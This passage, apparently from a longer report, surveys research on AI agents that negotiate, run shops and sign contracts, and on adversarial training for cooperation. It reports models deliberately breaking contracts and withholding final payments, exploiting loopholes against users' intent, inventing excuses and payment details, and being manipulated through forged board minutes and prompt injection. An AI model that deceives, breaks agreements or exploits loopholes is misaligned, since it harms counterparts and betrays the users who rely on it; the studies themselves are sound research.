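where φ(x) describes the contract as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. To compare buyers with sellers, the researchers converted this value into a score:

score = (U(x) − d) / (highest possible U − d)

Here *d* is the value of the worst contract allowed, which is also what an agent gets if the talks fail. A score of 0 therefore means the agent did no better than if the talks had failed, and a score of 1 means it got its ideal contract.

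In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each row of the table covers 100 negotiations.

| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Sellers did no better when they knew that the buyer badly wanted a luxury interior, though this knowledge should have let them charge more for it. The buyers did better. The drop in the sellers' average score is less than twice its standard error, so it could be chance. But the averages may cover only completed deals, as they do in a companion experiment, and so leave out the extra failed negotiations. If so, counting each failure as 0 lowers the informed seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31, while the buyer's stays at about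 0.56.

Cosentino and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and usually correctly. The sellers used this knowledge to please the buyer. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases. The price was almost the same whichever side gave way on the model or the interior, so the sellers got little in return for conceding them.

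The first price anyone mentioned predicted the final price much better than either side's actual priorities did. Cosentino and colleagues also required both agents, before every offer, to name something to give up and something to ask for. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% without making the deals more efficient.

A counterpart could exploit such a seller by opening with a low price and asking for a lot, even if the seller believed nothing false. Being more suspicious would not help the seller, because it lacks a plan for trading one concession against another.

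### Markets in which Claude trades with Claude

Differences in bargaining skill also matter when the goods are real. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee had a budget of $100, and agents then did all the bargaining without consulting them. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

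Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time. Two of the four versions used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Opus users completed about two more deals than Haiku users. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

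The employees did not notice the difference. They rated individual deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the deals Haiku made. Like the buyer who trusts every supplier and still earns a positive average, they had no obvious sign of a problem.

Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but these instructions had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive, so the losses are evidence of weaker bargaining by Haiku rather than misplaced trust.

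Even this friendly market contained untrue statements. One agent, arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a late reply and blamed a house move that it had apparently made up. Anthropic suspects the agent was playing the part of a person chatting online. The agent had little to gain from the story, so a counterpart that treated every false statement as attempted exploitation would have misjudged this one.

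Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled experiment in which employees in six offices traded books through their agents. Participants had a short chat with Claude about their tastes and separately ranked ten books. The agents' rankings matched the participants' own on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their users' tastes. As in the previous experiment, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

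凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, adds that agents instructed to be ruthless did slightly better in the book market. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Nobody had deceived these agents, and whether they made a mistake depends on how much their users cared about colleagues they might never meet.

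According to 凤凰网, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents over matters such as employment contracts and leases. In one of them, an agent tried to make the other side reveal private information through prompt injection, which means putting commands into a message in the hope that the other model will obey them. The attack relies on a model's habit of following instructions in messages, which is useful when they come from its own user.

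### Shops that gave goods away

The clearest examples of misplaced trust come from small shops that Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run. In the first, opened in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the office's messaging system. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run a shop. A second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and Anthropic also lent the shop to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for a third trial. These incidents from the three trials had quite different causes.

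| What happened | What customers did | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The shop handed out discount codes, a bag of chips and a tungsten cube | Asked for them | Eagerness to please |
| It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost | Ordered them | Failure to check prices |
| It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist | Nothing | Invention by the model |
| It ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 | Made the offer | Poor business sense |
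| It nearly signed an illegal contract to fix the price of onions in advance | Proposed the contract | Ignorance of a 1958 law |
| It announced that an employee had won election as the business's chief executive | Claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a name | Misplaced trust |
| It cut all prices to zero | Produced fake minutes of a board meeting | Misplaced trust |

The shop relied on a customer's false statement only in the last two cases. The customers who asked for discounts broke no rule or promise, but at most the custom that people don't keep pressing a shopkeeper who can't say no. When one of them pointed out that a discount for Anthropic employees made little sense because almost all of the shop's customers worked there, the shop agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

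PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the fake minutes came from the Wall Street Journal, where nearly 70 journalists dealt with the shop. The minutes suspended the authority of a second AI agent that supervised the shopkeeper. On another occasion, the journalists got all prices cut to zero by persuading the shopkeeper to embrace its "communist roots". The shopkeeper also gave away a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Forging a board's minutes to get free goods could be fraud in an ordinary shop, but these journalists were there to test the system, so the forgery was within its rules.

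Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase went much better in the company's own offices. The shop found goods reliably, sold them at a profit and rarely had a week with a loss. Employees who set out to fool it still succeeded. The newer models may explain some of the improvement, but Anthropic had also given them better tools, and customers had started to tire of asking for discounts, so the effects are hard to separate.

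One of Anthropic's additions was a second agent, a chief executive, to keep the shopkeeper disciplined. Afterwards, the shop gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credit. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. The copies of KataGo that trained against each other also shared blind spots.

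Fixed procedures helped more. Anthropic had the shop look up prices and delivery times before answering a request. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but the shop's promises became more realistic. The shop could also collect payment before ordering anything, which protects it from customers who never intend to pay without its having to identify them. Honest customers only have to pay a little sooner.

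## Contracts and the terms they leave out

When a shop collects payment first, its customers have to rely on it to deliver. When enough money is at stake, people usually write a contract, which turns some of their expectations about each other into formal rules. The contract helps only with the expectations they think to write down, and only if breaking a term has consequences.

### Why contracts have gaps

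In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a power plant that opens next to a coal mine to burn its coal. The two sign a long-term contract that fixes the coal's quantity, quality and price. But coal can contain many impurities, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it. The mine can then demand a high price for cleaner coal, because coal from anywhere else would be very expensive for the plant to bring in.

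The mine breaks no term of the contract, but it exploits the plant's assumption that a supplier would send coal its customer could use. In Hart's theory, the plant foresees this danger, so it may choose a site between several mines and pay more for transport. Like the buyer who always asks for a specification, the plant then gives up part of what it could have earned with an honest supplier.

Hart calls such a contract incomplete. Whoever owns the asset has the residual control right, which is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The plant could therefore protect itself by buying the mine and ordering low-ash coal. But the mine's manager would then need permission to try out her ideas, and the plant could take some of the gains, so she would have less reason to look for improvements.

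Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*). People can't think of everything, and writing down every case would cost too much. Some facts can't be proved to a court. A party may also know about a gap and keep quiet, because raising it would reveal valuable information.

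### What people rely on instead

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, compare a contract with a reward function, the formula used to score an AI system's performance. Suppose a robot earns reward for every box it carries across a room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot will knock it over, because doing so does not reduce its reward. A human worker whose contract pays only for boxes will walk around the vase. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or fire her, that other employers might hear about it, and that she would feel ashamed.

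In legal language, her contract has an implied term about vases. Courts, customs and reputations supply such terms, so people can sign incomplete contracts without being reckless. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult these outside norms. They don't think a developer could simply build the norms in, because the right answer depends on the situation. Nobody will care about the vase if the boxes contain equipment that injured people urgently need.

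An agent that relies on a counterpart's good faith is relying on that counterpart having something to lose. A worker who acts in bad faith can lose her job or reputation, but an AI counterpart that trades under a new name each time might lose nothing.

People who feel badly treated also hold back within the terms of a contract, which Hart calls shading. He and two colleagues tested this with students who played buyers and sellers. Some contracts fixed a price near 10, and others let the buyer choose a price between 10 and 16 later. After each sale, the seller could pay a small amount to make the buyer lose much more. The players changed partners every time, so a selfish seller had no reason to do this. Yet shading was common when the buyer had chosen the price and rare under the fixed price, even though the fixed price left the seller almost no profit.

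This was self-sabotage, but the sellers stopped when the terms seemed fair, unlike a counterpart who only wants to do harm. Poor performance that breaks no term may therefore come from a partner who feels unfairly treated, and a buyer who responds by tightening the terms could make things worse.

### A contract between a customer and a caterer

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models keep their contracts. Its simulation, ContractSim, has two stages. In the negotiation stage, a customer and a caterer exchange proposals in ordinary English for up to 50 rounds. In the performance stage, they carry out a contract over 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks and the caterer delivers pizza, pasta and soup in even weeks, so the customer pays once before the first delivery and once after the last. Both sides see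 every payment and delivery, but only the caterer sees when ingredient prices change or when ingredients spoil or fail to arrive.

The researchers also wrote three reference agents, which are planning programs rather than language models. The Rational Complier earns as much as it can while keeping the contract. If uᵢ is its payoff, it chooses the policy that solves

maximise E[uᵢ] against a compliant counterpart, subject to P(contract kept) ≥ 0.95

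The 5% allowance covers bad luck, such as spoiled ingredients. The Rational Exploiter drops the constraint and gives its best response to a Rational Complier:

maximise E[uᵢ] against a Rational Complier

The Rational Conditional Complier behaves like the Rational Complier until it sees the counterpart break the contract, then switches to the best response to a Rational Exploiter.

In practice, the Rational Exploiter never pays or delivers anything. This is the best policy for a caterer whose customer pays no matter what, since buying ingredients would only reduce its profit. It is not always best for a customer, because a caterer with little money of its own can't cook without payments. Against the Rational Complier, a customer that never paid ended up with $265 in cash and food, compared with about $343 for one that kept the contract. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, exploited the caterer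 more profitably than the Rational Exploiter did, paying most of what it owed and ending up with $373.80.

### Negotiating the terms

The three models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Every pairing negotiated three times in each of six environments, and 159 of the 162 negotiations ended in agreement. A separate language model translated each contract into a list of prices, deliveries and payments so that the researchers could calculate its value.

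About 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than with no deal. Most of these came from the two environments with the most uncertainty. In one of those environments, both sides gained on average in only three of the nine pairings. Even there, a simple program that opened with high demands and gradually lowered them could find deals that helped both sides.

The models also left out every optional clause about what to do if something went wrong. In ContractSim, a substitution clause lets the caterer make up for missing pizzas with extra pasta, a rollover clause lets it deliver them in the next round, and a deduction clause reduces the next payment. Without these clauses, a caterer whose mozzarella has spoiled is in breach, and a Rational Conditional Complier will respond to this false alarm by no longer paying it.

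### Who broke the contract

For the performance tests, Sajja and colleagues generated 180 contracts themselves so that weak negotiating would not affect the results. A language model played one side and a reference agent the other. Three models, two roles, three reference agents and 180 contracts make 3,240 of the 4,860 games they report. The rest seem to be games between reference agents.

The first two columns below show how often each model was the first to break a contract with a Rational Conditional Complier. The last two show how often it still complied on its later turns after a Rational Exploiter had broken the contract.

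| Model | Broke first, as customer | Broke first, as caterer | Complied after a breach, as customer | Complied after a breach, as caterer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% | 22.2% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% | 0% | 0% |

The models broke between 16% and 90% of their contracts with a cooperative counterpart. Bad luck explains little of this, since a Rational Conditional Complier in the caterer's role failed to deliver in only 2.8% of games. The models also did not break fewer contracts when the terms were easier to meet.

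GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment, after all the food had arrived. It kept the contract on 83.1% of its turns before any breach by the caterer, which is close to the 83.3% that making five of six payments would give. A customer that started with $200 and kept the contract gained an average of $143.80 from the deal. GPT-5.6 Sol gained $166.10, about 16% more.

Claude Opus 5.5 read the models' written reasoning and classified about 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of the caterers', averaged across the three models. When Claude Opus 5 was a caterer, 89% of its breaches were deliberate, compared with 28% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which mostly ran out of ingredients or cash. Retaliating against Gemini would often have meant punishing bad planning, as with the Diplomacy models that bungled their orders.

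The story framing the game also affected how often the agent broke the contract. The researchers turned one catering environment into a game about renting computing power, keeping the same structure but multiplying all sums of money by 1,000. Across both roles and all three reference agents, the share of games in which Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first rose from 32% to 57%.

### Are the models gullible?

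The models mostly protected themselves against the Rational Exploiter. They usually stopped complying soon after it did. Claude Opus 5 as a customer was the slowest to stop, complying on 22.2% of its later turns. These results suggest that current models are not simply gullible.

The financial losses were less reassuring in the caterer role. When the customer never paid, a caterer could avoid any loss by buying nothing, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Claude Opus 5 lost an average of $19.60 before it gave up, more than two-thirds of the $28.40 that the Rational Complier lost. Gemini lost $11.40.

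The experiment also made exploitation unusually easy to recognise. The exploiter broke the contract at its first opportunity, and the breach appeared as a missing payment or delivery. Neither side could send messages after signing, so neither could make excuses or use persuasion, which the journalists used in Claude's shop. The researchers also told the models to maximise their own payoff, which may have offset any eagerness to please.

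### The last payment

A counterpart that honours almost the whole contract is harder to defend against. Suppose a caterer makes five deliveries that cost it 8 each, and the customer owes 10 after each one. The caterer should make a profit of 5 × 2 = 10. If the customer withholds the fifth payment, the caterer has spent 40 and received 40, so one breach eliminates its profit.

Suppose each delivery is worth 12 to the customer. The customer gains 5 × 2 = 10 by honouring the contract and 20 by withholding the last payment. If it withheld an earlier payment, a caterer that cooperates conditionally would stop delivering, and the customer would gain less. Conditional cooperation cannot deter a breach after the fifth delivery, because the caterer has nothing left to withhold. The Learned Deviator in Diplomacy exploited the same weakness by waiting to break agreements until its partners could do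 little in return.

A caterer that foresees the breach could refuse to sign, but this threat works only against large breaches. With ten deliveries, the caterer would earn 20 from an honest customer and 10 from one that withholds the last payment, which is still better than no deal. Sajja and colleagues make the general point that a small, late breach may avoid both refusal, because it is small, and retaliation, because it is late.

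Customers can be exploited too. In ContractSim, a caterer that never delivered collected an average of $56.30 before the customer, a Rational Conditional Complier, stopped paying. A caterer that fulfilled the whole contract earned $49. The difference could be due to chance, but the customer's conditional cooperation clearly gave the caterer little reason to deliver.

Even if nobody cheats, the last step can destroy value. In one of Hart's examples, a manager owes an investor 80 and has only 40. Her business would earn 100 in the next period and then end, while selling its assets now would bring in 60. Both could do better if she kept the business going and promised the investor part of the 100. But the investor cannot make her share the 100 once it arrives, so he does not believe the promise. He sells the assets for 60, and together they end up with 40 less than if the business had continued.

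### Changing when the money moves

Paying before each delivery would protect the caterer, but the customer would then have to trust the caterer not to take the fifth payment without delivering. If the caterer did that, the customer would gain 2 on each of the first four deliveries and lose 10 on the last, for a total of −2.

Smaller stages reduce the amount at risk. If the same food arrived in 50 deliveries that each cost 0.80 and earned 1, withholding the last payment would lower the caterer's profit from 10 to 9. But more deliveries take more work, and some goods don't come in small pieces.

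A deposit can remove the customer's incentive to withhold the last payment. Suppose the customer leaves slightly more than 10 with a neutral third party, which hands it to the caterer if the payment does not arrive. The customer then loses more than they gain by withholding it. But the third party must be able to check that the food was delivered, or the caterer could claim the deposit without cooking. Collateral similarly protects the investor in Hart's example, who can lend more safely when the business has assets he could seize and sell.

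Repeated dealing can also give a customer reason to pay, as in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as neither side knows which contract will be the last. A customer that withholds the final payment on a contract gains 10 now but gives up 10 on every later contract. Paying is at least as good as withholding if the probability of another contract after each one is 1/2 or more.

Reputation can have the same effect when the next contract is with someone else. *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests for language models in social dilemmas, includes a version in which players meet new partners each round and see how those partners behaved before. A customer that withholds one payment in six has still kept more than 80% of its obligations, so a useful record would show more than the overall rate. It would show whether an agent kept its word when breaking it was most profitable.

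### Writing more terms

The models could also have written better contracts. When Sajja and colleagues advised them to consider clauses for things that might go wrong, the models added more such clauses, but the contracts became hardly more complete or easier to fulfil. The models also broke contracts no less often when the contracts already contained these clauses. A clause that excuses missing pizzas prevents some false alarms, but it also excuses a caterer that left them out on purpose, because the customer cannot see into the kitchen.

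Adding more detailed terms to a contract can even worsen performance on whatever the contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result from economics that helps explain this. When only some of a person's tasks are easy to measure, a weaker reward for those tasks can give a better result overall. Teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving, and mechanics paid for each completed repair may mislead customers into buying repairs they don't need. Likewise, a customer who fines the caterer for every missing pizza might get the right number of pizzas, but smaller ones.

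Penalties have another drawback. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as purchasing assistants for companies subject to a regulation. Stating the penalty could lead a model to treat a legal duty as a calculation, and the calculation could favour breaking the law. Some models treated the regulation as binding however it was worded, but others broke it when the penalty was low. Under identical conditions, compliance differed by 46 percentage points between models. A customer that weighs the penalty against the gain would not be deterred by a fine of 4 for withholding a payment of 10.

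### Telling the agent to keep its word

Direct instructions changed behaviour much more than extra clauses did. In some ContractSim games, the researchers told the model to avoid being the first to break the contract and to plan ahead so that it would not be forced to. In others, they told it that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts if it broke this one. These instructions reduced first breaches by the models to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. In Anthropic's Project Swap, by contrast, instructions mattered less than the choice of model.

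Keeping the contract also lowered the models' earnings. Given both instructions, the models earned about as much as the Rational Conditional Complier when they played the customer, but much less when they played the caterer. Breaking contracts had apparently compensated for their weak planning in the kitchen.

An owner can give such instructions only to their own agent. The agent's restraint mainly benefits the counterpart, so an owner who cares only about this contract earns more by omitting them. If every owner does so, they face the same social dilemma the contract was meant to solve. Sajja and colleagues conclude that trustworthy contracting will probably require real institutions that give agents a reason to comply.

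### Contracts that enforce themselves

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studied agents that can sign automatically enforced contracts. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between them, and any other agent can veto it. If none does, the agents can still choose any action, but the program transfers reward as the contract requires.

They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which all the payoffs are losses. Under the contract, a player who defects pays the other 1.5, so the payments cancel out if both defect.

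| Own choice | Other's choice | Payoff without the contract | Payoff with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | −1 | −1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | −1.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −3 | −1.5 |
| Defect | Defect | −2 | −2 |

The contract makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does, whereas defecting is always better without it. Any transfer above 1 would be enough to have this effect. Both players want to sign because each expects a payoff of −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

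The researchers proved that this works well beyond the prisoner's dilemma. If every agent can see the full state of the game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, the agents achieve the highest possible total reward in every equilibrium without empty threats. The proof requires that only one agent propose contracts, and that agent can keep the entire gain. If several agents can propose them, the total reward may fall short of the maximum.

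Training agents to use contracts was harder than proving that contracts work. In one test game, agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and a contract can pay agents for each piece of rubbish they remove. With four or eight agents, ordinary reinforcement learning worked poorly, probably because the agents had to judge contracts before they knew how everyone would behave under them. The researchers therefore had the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts first, then learn which ones to propose and accept. In the more complex games, this nearly always matched or beat a single program that controlled all the agents. The exception was a game in which two agents had so much food that they hardly got in each other's way.

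In Wyse, Bustos and colleagues' *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models wrote their own contracts in a game that combines bargaining with moving towards a goal. Some contracts compiled into code, and others were written in ordinary language that somebody had to interpret later. The contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading did.

Automatic enforcement solves the last-step problem, because an agent cannot withhold a payment that the program makes for it, but it does not solve the problem of the coal mine. Christoffersen and colleagues wrote the possible terms by hand for each game. In one game, agents destroy a shared orchard if they pick apples where few are left. The contract therefore charges an agent for taking an apple with fewer than four others nearby, but not for taking one with four nearby, even when the orchard as a whole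 is doing badly.

### Using a gap without breaking a term

ContractSim tests whether agents keep the terms they have agreed on, but provides little evidence about how they act when a contract leaves terms out. The researchers told the models to specify every price, quantity and payment. The caterer could deliver too few pizzas but had no option to deliver pizzas of poor quality. The researchers left very incomplete contracts to future work.

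The closest available test uses ambiguous instructions instead of contracts. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many of their objects, such as gold rings, as possible while complying with the user's request. The user then asked for "some". Giving one object arguably satisfies the request, although most people who ask for some rings want more than one.

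Llama 3.1 70B gave a single object in 318 of 480 trials. Models that used this loophole did so whether the objects were cheap or expensive, and even when they had 10,000 of them. They understood the user. In a separate multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 70B always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one object.

In another experiment, Choi and colleagues used an ambiguous tax law that set a higher rate for anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity". A single person in New York who has donated pays the higher rate if "lives in Texas and is married" is one condition, but not if "is married or has donated to charity" is. The researchers then swapped the rates, so a model acting as a tax agent had to switch readings to save its client money. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 72B were among the models that tended to choose whichever reading saved the client money.

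These models are old, and the researchers had given them goals that conflicted with the user's. Several other models, including small ones trained to reason at length, did not use the loopholes. Still, the experiments show that a model can know what someone meant and act on a more convenient reading. A Rational Conditional Complier could not counter this, because it retaliates only when a counterpart breaks a stated term. It would keep paying the coal mine for high-ash coal until the contract ran out.

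## Adversarial training and how to keep it from teaching distrust

Contracts and penalties change what a counterpart can gain by exploiting an agent. A developer can also prepare the agent in advance by letting it practise with a counterpart that searches for its weaknesses. This is adversarial training. It involves two agents, a victim and an adversary, with opposite goals:

adversary: minimise U(π_victim, π_adversary)

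victim: maximise U(π_victim, π_adversary)

Here U is the victim's average reward. The adversary finds a weakness, the victim learns to withstand the attack, and the adversary looks for another. In a zero-sum game such as Go, the adversary and the victim have the same goals as ordinary players. This training taught KataGo to beat the attacks it had trained on, but not new ones.

In a cooperative game, an adversary can lower the victim's reward more easily, by sabotaging the shared task. In Overcooked, for example, it can block the plates so that no soup is served. The reward then stays at zero whatever the victim does, so the victim learns nothing about working with others. This is self-sabotage, because both cooks receive the same reward and the adversary loses its own too.

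*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small game in which both players receive the same payoff. The payoffs below reproduce the paper's results. The victim chooses a row and the adversary chooses a column.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The adversary always plays E. The victim gets −1 whatever it does, so training favors neither row.

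### Adversaries that would suit some partner

Lauffer and colleagues' remedy is called rationality-preserving policy optimisation. It limits the adversary to policies that are a best response to at least one possible partner:

minimise U(π_victim, π_adversary), subject to π_adversary ∈ BR(π′) for some partner policy π′

BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′. The partner π′ does not have to resemble the victim or take part in the game.

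This rules out E, because no partner makes it worth playing. C earns 1 with a partner who plays A, D earns 1 with a partner who plays B, and either C or D earns at least 0.5 with a partner who mixes the two. If the victim always plays A, the adversary now chooses D, which would be the right choice with a partner who plays B. The victim gets 0, but it can learn from the loss, because B would have earned 1.

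If the victim switches to B, the adversary switches to C. If the victim instead plays A with probability *p* and B otherwise, it earns *p* against C and 1 − *p* against D. The lower of these is highest when *p* is 1/2, so the victim secures 0.5 with every rational partner by playing A and B with equal probability.

This security can lower the victim's payoff. An agent trained with a partner who always plays C would earn 1 with that partner, twice what the victim would earn. The victim has to mix because it moves only once and cannot see what its partner is doing. In a longer game, it could watch its partner and adapt.

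The constraint has no effect in zero-sum games, because the policy that hurts the victim most also earns the adversary the most reward and is therefore already a best response to the victim.

### Training the adversary through a manipulator

A developer cannot check every possible partner to see whether an adversary would suit one of them, so in practice Lauffer and colleagues use a method called rational policy gradient, which supplies a partner. This partner, called a manipulator, never plays with the victim. The adversary trains with it in a separate copy of the game and tries to get as much reward as it can, while the manipulator plays in whatever way will give the adversary habits that hurt the victim. To produce a cook who walks counterclockwise, for example, the manipulator could walk counterclockwise too.

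Each update has four steps:

1. The program copies the adversary and lets the copy take one or more learning steps with the manipulator.
2. The copy plays with the victim.
3. The program adjusts the manipulator so that the same learning steps would produce an adversary that leaves the victim with less.
4. The real adversary takes one ordinary learning step with the manipulator.

Let θ stand for the numbers that define the adversary's neural network and θᴹ for those that define the manipulator's. When the copy takes a single learning step, the first and third steps are

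θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ U_adversary(θ, θᴹ)

θᴹ ← θᴹ − β ∇_θᴹ U_victim(θ_victim, θ′)

∇ gives the direction in which a small change raises the reward fastest, and α and β set the size of the change. The manipulator can influence the victim's reward only through θ′, the adversary after learning, which depends on how the manipulator played. Steering another agent's learning like this is called opponent shaping. Once training ends, the developer discards the manipulator.

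Looking several learning steps ahead also makes training more stable. In the small matrix game, a victim and an adversary that react only to each other's latest move can chase each other from A to B and from D to C. With a longer look-ahead, the manipulator accounts for how the adversary will learn, and the victim settles on the equal mixture.

The adversary also plays a few training games with the victim itself. Otherwise it might do badly against the victim merely because it meets situations it has never seen. Lauffer and colleagues gave these games a weight of 0.1 in Overcooked. Too much weight would cancel the manipulator's influence.

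The method's manipulators made one of the training algorithms take about three times as long. Lauffer and colleagues also have not proved that the method always produces a policy that is a best response to someone.

### What the attacks found

In a small Overcooked kitchen called Cramped Room, an agent trained through self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a rational adversary. The agent relied on both cooks walking clockwise around each other, but the adversary walked counterclockwise, and each waited for the other to move aside. An adversary that blocked the plates would have lowered the score just as much without revealing this habit.

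Lauffer and colleagues compared several attacks in a coin-collecting game. Two agents each gather red and green coins and then meet, and the program draws one coin at random from each collection. Each agent gets 1 point if the colours match and nothing otherwise. In the version below, the agents could not see each other's position.

The sabotage attack minimises the victim's reward without constraint. The rational attack also minimises it, but with the help of a manipulator. The regret attack also uses a manipulator, but searches for a partner with whom the victim does badly and another agent does well.

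| How the victim trained | Reward in training | Sabotage attack | Rational attack | Regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with a manipulator | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret training without a manipulator | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Regret training with a manipulator | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

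The self-play agent earned a reward of 0.96 against the rational attack, higher than any agent trained with an adversary. The rational and regret attacks both use a manipulator and search among rational partners, and the regret attack found one that cut the self-play agent's reward to 0.16. A perfect search for the lowest reward would have found that partner too, so the 0.96 reflects a weak search and does not show that self-play made the agent safe. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that the rational attack finds weaknesses inconsistently.

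In the regret attack experiments, training with a manipulator raised the victim's reward against the manipulator from 0.16 to 0.72 or 0.84, depending on the method. Ordinary adversarial training left the victim unable to score with anyone, because its adversary had kept it from earning a single point during training.

### Partners that are different on purpose

Developers can also use adversarial methods to build a varied population of training partners. A method called adversarial diversity rewards pairs of agents for scoring well with their own partner and badly with members of other pairs. This should produce pairs with different conventions, but it can also reward sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues give this example, again with a shared payoff:

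| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

One pair can play A and C while the other plays B and E. Each pair then earns 1, and mixed pairs earn 0. If the first pair's column player switches from C to D, that pair earns only 0.9, but a stranger who plays B gets −1. With the weights that Lauffer and colleagues used in their experiments, this raises the diversity score from 2 to 2.15. But D is worse than C whatever the other player does, so the rationality constraint excludes it.

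The same thing happened in Cramped Room. Agents trained with ordinary adversarial diversity scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. Agents trained with CoMeDi, an earlier method designed to prevent sabotage, scored 220 and 2. Both kinds of agent stood in front of the plate dispenser when they met an unfamiliar partner. Agents trained with manipulators scored 240 with everyone in their population. Cooks can therefore learn to work with partners who move differently, so the clockwise agent's trouble in this kitchen was avoidable.

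These agents were also flexible in the coin game when they could see each other. Two of them would start by collecting different colours and then, in response to the mismatch, pick up a matching coin for part of the reward. In Forced Coordination, a harder kitchen, agents trained this way cooperated almost perfectly with partners from the other methods, whereas self-play agents often scored close to zero with those partners.

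### Preparing for the worst or minimising regret

The regret attack and the rational attack have different goals, and the difference affects whether training teaches an agent to distrust its partners. An agent's regret with a given partner is what the best possible agent would earn with that partner minus what this agent earns:

regret = V(partner, best response to partner) − V(partner, agent)

An agent plays ten rounds of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player) against each of two counterparts. One always defects. The other cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects in every later round. The agent can earn at most 10 against the permanent defector, by defecting every round, and at most 32 against the conditional cooperator, by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last.

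| Agent | With permanent defector | With conditional cooperator | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Always defects | 10 | 14 | 10 | 18 |
| Cooperates until the other defects | 9 | 30 | 9 | 2 |

Training for the highest worst-case payoff favours an agent that always defects over one that cooperates until the other defects, because with a bad partner the first gets 10 and the second gets 9. But the agent that always defects gets 16 less with a good partner. Training for the lowest regret favours the agent that cooperates until the other defects.

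Choosing partners by regret also keeps useless ones out of training. If a kitchen needs two cooks and one stands in a corner all day, even the best response to that cook scores nothing, so the agent has no regret and the adversary gains nothing by choosing that cook.

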